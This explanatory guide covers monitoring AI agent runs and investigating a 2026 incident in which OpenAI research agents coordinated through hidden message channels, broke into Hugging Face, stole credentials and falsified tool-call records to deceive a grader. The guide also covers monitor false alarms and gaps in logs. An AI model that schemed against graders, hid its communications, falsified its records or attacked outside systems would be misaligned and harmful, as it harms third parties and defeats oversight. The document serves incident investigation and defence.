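Suppose an operator has 10,000 runs a day, the monitor raises a false alarm on 2% of them, and a reviewer needs 10 minutes to check each alert. The 200 false alarms would take about 33 hours to check each day, or six people reviewing for about six hours each. The table also assumes that one run a day contains a serious incident and the monitor catches 90% of such incidents. All the figures are illustrative.

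| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Reviewer hours per day | False alarms per real incident caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 33 | 222 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 3.3 | 22 |
| 0.02% | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |

A shortage of reviewers quickly causes delays. One person on duty around the clock could check 144 alerts a day. If 200 arrived each day, 56 would be left over after the first day, and a new alert would wait more than nine hours. The operator would miss a 30-minute target even if the monitor raised the alert immediately.

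Small tests can't show whether a monitor is accurate enough for this many runs. For example, the test of AgentSpy's rules could not rule out a false-alarm rate of about 9%, which would mean 900 alerts and 150 hours of work a day. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.2%, the operator would need about 1,500 harmless runs with no false alarms.

Most large operators will therefore need a model to check the alerts before people do. Anthropic had little choice but to use one when it searched 9.2 million past transcripts, which would have taken people about 1.5 million hours to review at 10 minutes each. In the example, a second model that dismissed 95% of the false alarms would leave 10 a day, or less than two hours of work. But it would also dismiss some real incidents. If each stage catches 90% of real incidents and the stages' mistakes are independent, together they catch only 81%.

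Reviewers make mistakes too, especially when nearly every alert they check is false. By spring 2026, flawed training environments at Anthropic were appearing faster than staff could fix or remove them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct alerts about these environments as false positives, which left the flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing an alert.

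An operator can test both the monitor and the reviewers by adding a few transcripts of known incidents to the queue without telling the reviewers which ones. The share of these incidents the reviewers catch and the time they take show how well the whole process works. The test should include at least one transcript in which the agent gives a convincing but false explanation for what it did.

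## Reconstructing an incident from incomplete records

Investigators usually have to work with incomplete records. In the best-documented example, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the package repository that agents had used to exchange messages, and estimated how much was missing.

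An investigation like theirs has eight steps:

1. Preserve the records before repairing anything.
2. Define the period and the questions.
3. Collect records by several routes.
4. Put all the times on one clock.
5. Attribute each event to an agent run.
6. Compare records that came from independent sources.
7. Estimate what is missing.
8. State how confident each finding is.

### Preserving records before repairs

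Repairs often destroy evidence. After the repository failed on 4 July, OpenAI's responders took it offline and preserved its storage before bringing up a replacement, which was the right order. But the replacement started with an empty cache, and the investigators' copy of the messages came from that cache. METR therefore saw no messages and only one transcript from before 6 July.

OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator control of the machines that ran the repository. METR considers it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any way that mattered, but cannot rule it out. An operator who discovers misuse of a shared service should copy its contents immediately and again later, because comparing the copies can reveal deletions.

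Investigators can also use the model itself as evidence by testing how it behaves in similar situations. OpenAI encrypted the research model that ran about 95% of the agents and barred its own researchers from using it. This kept the model safe but prevented METR from running these tests.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) says that a report on a security incident involving an agent may need more than logs, including the agent's memory and every access to it, its permissions, its connections to other agents, and the versions of its tools. Agents combine tools and data sources while they run, so the combination that led to an incident may never have existed during testing. An investigator who has only the agent's code may be unable to recreate that combination.

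Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone notices a compromise that built up in small steps. This is a good reason to keep cheap records longer. In the earlier storage example, keeping a year of system events and transcripts would cost about $52 a month.

### Defining the period and the questions

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts that METR reviewed date from 7 July or later. But agents had been leaving each other notes since May. According to OpenAI, the agents that started the July exchange ran on a model that it had trained while an earlier exchange was active. Records from the agreed period could therefore show how the attack unfolded, but not how the agents had learned to cooperate.

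An investigator should examine the period from the first trace of the method the agents used, even if it caused no harm at the time, until the agents had lost all access. If evidence suggests that relevant events happened outside that period, the investigator needs the authority to extend it.

Finding out why an incident happened matters as much as finding out when each event occurred. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three types. The table applies their framework to the Hugging Face attack, using findings from OpenAI and METR.

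| Type of cause | What it covers | Example from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | How developers trained and built the agent | Training had rewarded some runs in which agents got around restrictions |
| Contextual factors | The task, tools and information in this case | Many tasks were impossible, and the agents shared a repository |
| Cognitive errors | The agent's mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Agents wrongly believed that the grader would read their transcripts |

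The evidence for the contextual factor is strong. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

The agents' reasoning error is harder to find without transcripts. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answers, but they feared that the grader would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about this check. METR found that the grader made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

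### Collecting records by several routes

The copied part of the repository contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million had names starting with "zz", the agents' convention for messages. More than a million of these were fragments of 5,855 files, which agents had split up because each entry could hold only a little text. About 63,000 were separate messages. Counting each "zz" entry as a message would have overstated the traffic by a factor of about 17.

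METR received the transcripts in stages. OpenAI selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web addresses and the names of vulnerabilities. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found by searching for the part of the repository where agents exchanged messages. Some of these were already in the first set.

Both sets came from keyword searches, but the second search did not depend on what OpenAI already knew about the attack. It also found agents that had used the message exchange for other purposes, and this changed the investigators' account in several ways:

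- They could follow a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that acted on it. Before the attack, most of the agents' activity on the exchange had gone into projects to deceive the grader, and the attack grew out of one of these.
- They discovered that agents had falsified some records, which an earlier search for deception had missed.
- They learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent.

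*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research investigator, as saying that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit.

The agents' motives show why investigators need several sources of evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported in July that the agents wanted to steal test solutions. METR later examined 100 agents that joined at the peak and classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the grader and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. Hugging Face's records could show what the agents took, but their reasons were in OpenAI's transcripts. METR's percentages are rough because a model did the classification and the investigators had no time to check it in detail.

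The transcripts also revealed other places where agents had communicated, including file-sharing services outside OpenAI. A search for attempts to delete messages turned up one of these channels by accident. OpenAI told the investigators that the copied part of the repository held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through that repository. The investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully.

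### Putting events in order

Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks and delays among the technical problems of reporting agent incidents. To correct a clock, an investigator can compare the times that two records give for the same event. If a sensor logs a connection at 10:14:01.5 and the proxy logs the same connection at 10:14:04.0, the proxy's clock is about 2.5 seconds ahead of the sensor's. The investigator should repeat the comparison at several points, because the difference can change during a long run.

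The OpenAI transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not recover the timestamps with the time and computing power available.

The investigators estimated times from the agents' own tool output instead. Agents sometimes ran a command that printed the time, or received a web response with a time in it. The investigators treated these times as fixed points and spaced the entries between them evenly. Suppose 60 entries lie between an output showing 10:00 and one showing 10:12. This method places the 30th entry at 10:06, but if the first entry was a build that took nine minutes, the 30th happened at about 10:10.

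In the larger of two tests of the method, METR hid a known time, estimated it from the known times around it and compared the two, repeating this about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. This test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur close together. Estimates are less reliable in long stretches without known times and near the start or end of a transcript.

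For the other check, OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators' times were correct to within seconds for the ten actions whose output contained the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten whose times they had estimated. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because by the Wilson method, ten successes out of ten are compatible with larger errors in up to 28% of cases.

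Two timelines give close times for an agent's discovery of exposed Hugging Face credentials, which lends the reconstruction some further support. METR dates the discovery to about 9:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI to 9:41. However, METR mentions two working credentials and OpenAI mentions 14, so they may be describing different moments in the same search.

The reconstructed times are accurate enough to put projects in order, but not to reliably show which of two agents acted first if the actions were a minute apart. In one case, a falsified record appeared to date from before the agents set up their message exchange. METR concluded that the time, the order of the transcript or the classification was probably wrong.

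### Attributing messages and estimating what is missing

Agents chose the names they posted under, but anyone could post under any name, and at least one agent impersonated another by accident. Some agents began adding cryptographic signatures on 13 July. Only 429 messages had one, less than 1% of the total, and a signature did not show which run held the key. The investigators had to trace messages back to transcripts before they could be confident that a name usually belonged to one agent.

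*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that logs may have to be combined when one agent continues another's work. At OpenAI, the agent that started the main message exchange passed its notes to a second agent with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments to others, but its transcript alone would not show where its plans came from.

#### Tracing 100 messages

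To estimate how complete the transcripts were, METR randomly sampled 100 messages from 7 to 13 July. An AI model then searched the transcripts for the action that produced each message.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The more detailed breakdown in METR's report adds up to 101, so it probably counts one message twice. This makes no practical difference.

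The table shows that the investigators had transcripts from the agents behind 99 of the 100 sampled messages. METR concludes that its transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the activity on the exchange. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because its 95% interval runs from about 95% to nearly 100%.

METR estimates that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of those agents' activity. For 93 out of 100, the interval is about 86% to 97%. Applied to 63,000 messages, that range leaves between about 2,200 and 8,700 with no matching action in the transcripts, and the missing actions could easily include an important one.

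The same check had shown how incomplete the first set was. In an earlier sample, 15 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of them to the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then traced 25% of about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, which suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity after allowing for missed matches. A search can therefore fail because the record is missing or because the search was poor. An investigator should test the search on messages whose senders are known.

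#### Why parts were missing

Container resets caused some of the losses. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and removed its latest activity from the transcript, but the messages it had already posted stayed in the repository. Two of the sampled messages came from a period erased this way. The agent that wrote them later found them and had no memory of sending them.

Other transcripts ended too early to cover three of the sampled messages, which appeared between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the last entry in the author's transcript. A background script sent one of them, and the script's container was evidently still running at the time.

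METR separately estimated from the timing and length of the resets that they had erased about 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the exchange. This fits the sample, but the losses were not spread evenly. The two largest waves of resets came late on 10 July and early on 11 July, around the time when agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. Those hours could be missing a much higher share of activity than average, so an investigator should draw a separate sample from the most important hours.

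The check also could not detect an agent that communicated only elsewhere, or an action that nobody wrote about, because it started from messages in one part of the repository. Logs from the network or from Hugging Face would be a better starting point for finding them.

Transcripts can also show failed actions that the repository doesn't record. When the investigators listed the messages in the transcripts, they counted about 110,000, far more than the repository contained. Some were duplicates, but METR thinks more were messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

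### Falsified records

METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool-call records that agents had falsified. These cases were small, obvious tests. METR's search missed some known examples, so the true share is probably higher. A more careful falsification might be undetectable from a transcript.

OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, stating that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". According to both accounts, no agent is known to have changed an entry after the logging system saved it. METR found many attempts to do so before 14 July, but no successes.

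The two accounts are also compatible on grading, because the grader did not review transcripts and so could not have been misled by a false entry. Whether they are compatible on monitoring depends on what the monitors read. If the monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators, they would have received the false entries, and OpenAI's statement would be wrong. If they read a separate log that the agents could not influence, both accounts could be correct. OpenAI does not identify the log, so the disagreement remains unresolved. OpenAI could resolve it by comparing the affected transcripts (METR found at least 96) with what its monitors received.

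For now, it is safer to assume that a monitor can receive false entries. Once investigators find a false entry in a transcript, they need to check the later entries against a record that the agent could not access, such as the log of a service the agent contacted.

### Matching records between organisations

For several days, OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same attack without knowing it. Two matches, the stolen credentials and the hostname of OpenAI's package repository, helped connect the cases on 20 July. According to OpenAI, a third match was the outside account where agents had stored their files, which Hugging Face had also found.

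The credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, since two unrelated intruders can find the same exposed password. The hostname was more specific because it belonged to a service that OpenAI ran internally. Together, the hostname and the outside account made a coincidence unlikely.

If Hugging Face had found the hostname by 17 July, when OpenAI first contacted the company, the two could have connected the cases three days earlier by exchanging identifiers. Organisations that suspect a shared incident should therefore compare hostnames, account names, file hashes and times in UTC, even if neither has a reason to blame the other. They can compare long, random access keys by exchanging hashes of the keys, without revealing them.

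An investigator checking Hugging Face's records against METR's has to match individual events, because the two organisations' totals measure different things and can't confirm each other. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files.

### How much access outside investigators need

In a July post summarised by The Decoder, METR listed what independent investigators should be able to do after a serious incident. METR could do only some of these things in its own investigation a few weeks later.

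| What METR asked for in July | What it had in August |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small parts missing |
| Interview staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

Jackson and Ford argue that the limits of the investigation are as worrying as the incident. OpenAI chose the investigators, the period and the data. The three investigators had six days and had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack.

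METR acknowledges most of this. In OpenAI's defence, it notes that the company cooperated voluntarily, invited the investigators back twice and supplied much more data when asked. The investigators took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 of free model use. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the removals marked in the report. METR also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

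The criticism of the scope is the hardest to answer. With more time and data, the investigators improved their account of July, but they still could not answer questions they had agreed not to examine, such as how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The critics and the investigators agree that the public should not have to depend on companies volunteering access, a view Jackson and Ford quote from one of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra.

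The lack of access to the main model is a narrower problem. It prevented experiments on how the model would behave in other circumstances, but the records of its actions were still available.

#### Using a model from the incident to analyse it

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check fully. It made several errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

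The reviewing model was also too lenient toward the agents. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, but the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the model suggested that the first review might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

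METR found no specific sign that the model had lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed. It responds to the criticism by saying that three people could not have read this much material in six days. That justifies using AI, but not relying on a model involved in the incident. A second model from another developer could have reviewed a sample of the same transcripts, and the investigators could then have read the parts where the two models disagreed. Confidentiality might rule out sending transcripts to a competitor, but OpenAI could have run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

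Investigators can also ask the model questions whose answers they can check. For example, a person can confirm in the transcript which action wrote a particular message. Explaining why an agent joined the attack takes much more judgement and more human reading.

### Stating confidence and meeting deadlines

A single confidence level for a whole report hides these differences. The table lists four of the findings and the confidence that the published evidence seems to support for each.

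| Finding | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | Direct copy of the repository, checked against transcripts | High |
| The main events happened in the order reported | Reconstructed times, with two checks | High for events hours apart, low for events a minute apart |
| Agents did not alter the stored messages | No successful attempt in the transcripts, but a late copy | Moderate |
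| Most agents joined the attack to learn about the grader | A model's classification of 100 agents, without a detailed check | Low to moderate |

Legal deadlines may require a report long before an investigator can complete such a table. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems has applied since 2 August 2026, although the main requirements for those systems start later.

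The Hugging Face case shows how early these deadlines fall. If both US limits had applied and had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, before the outside investigation began. The 15 days would have ended on 4 August. By then, the investigators had made one visit, had transcripts covering roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and did not yet know about the falsified records.

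A developer should plan to write at least two reports. The first can state what the records show directly, which systems and outside parties are affected, what the developer has preserved and which records it has not yet examined. It should leave motives and causes open unless the evidence is already strong. Later reports can add motives and causes, and should list every earlier statement that turned out to be wrong so that a regulator does not have to compare versions to find them.
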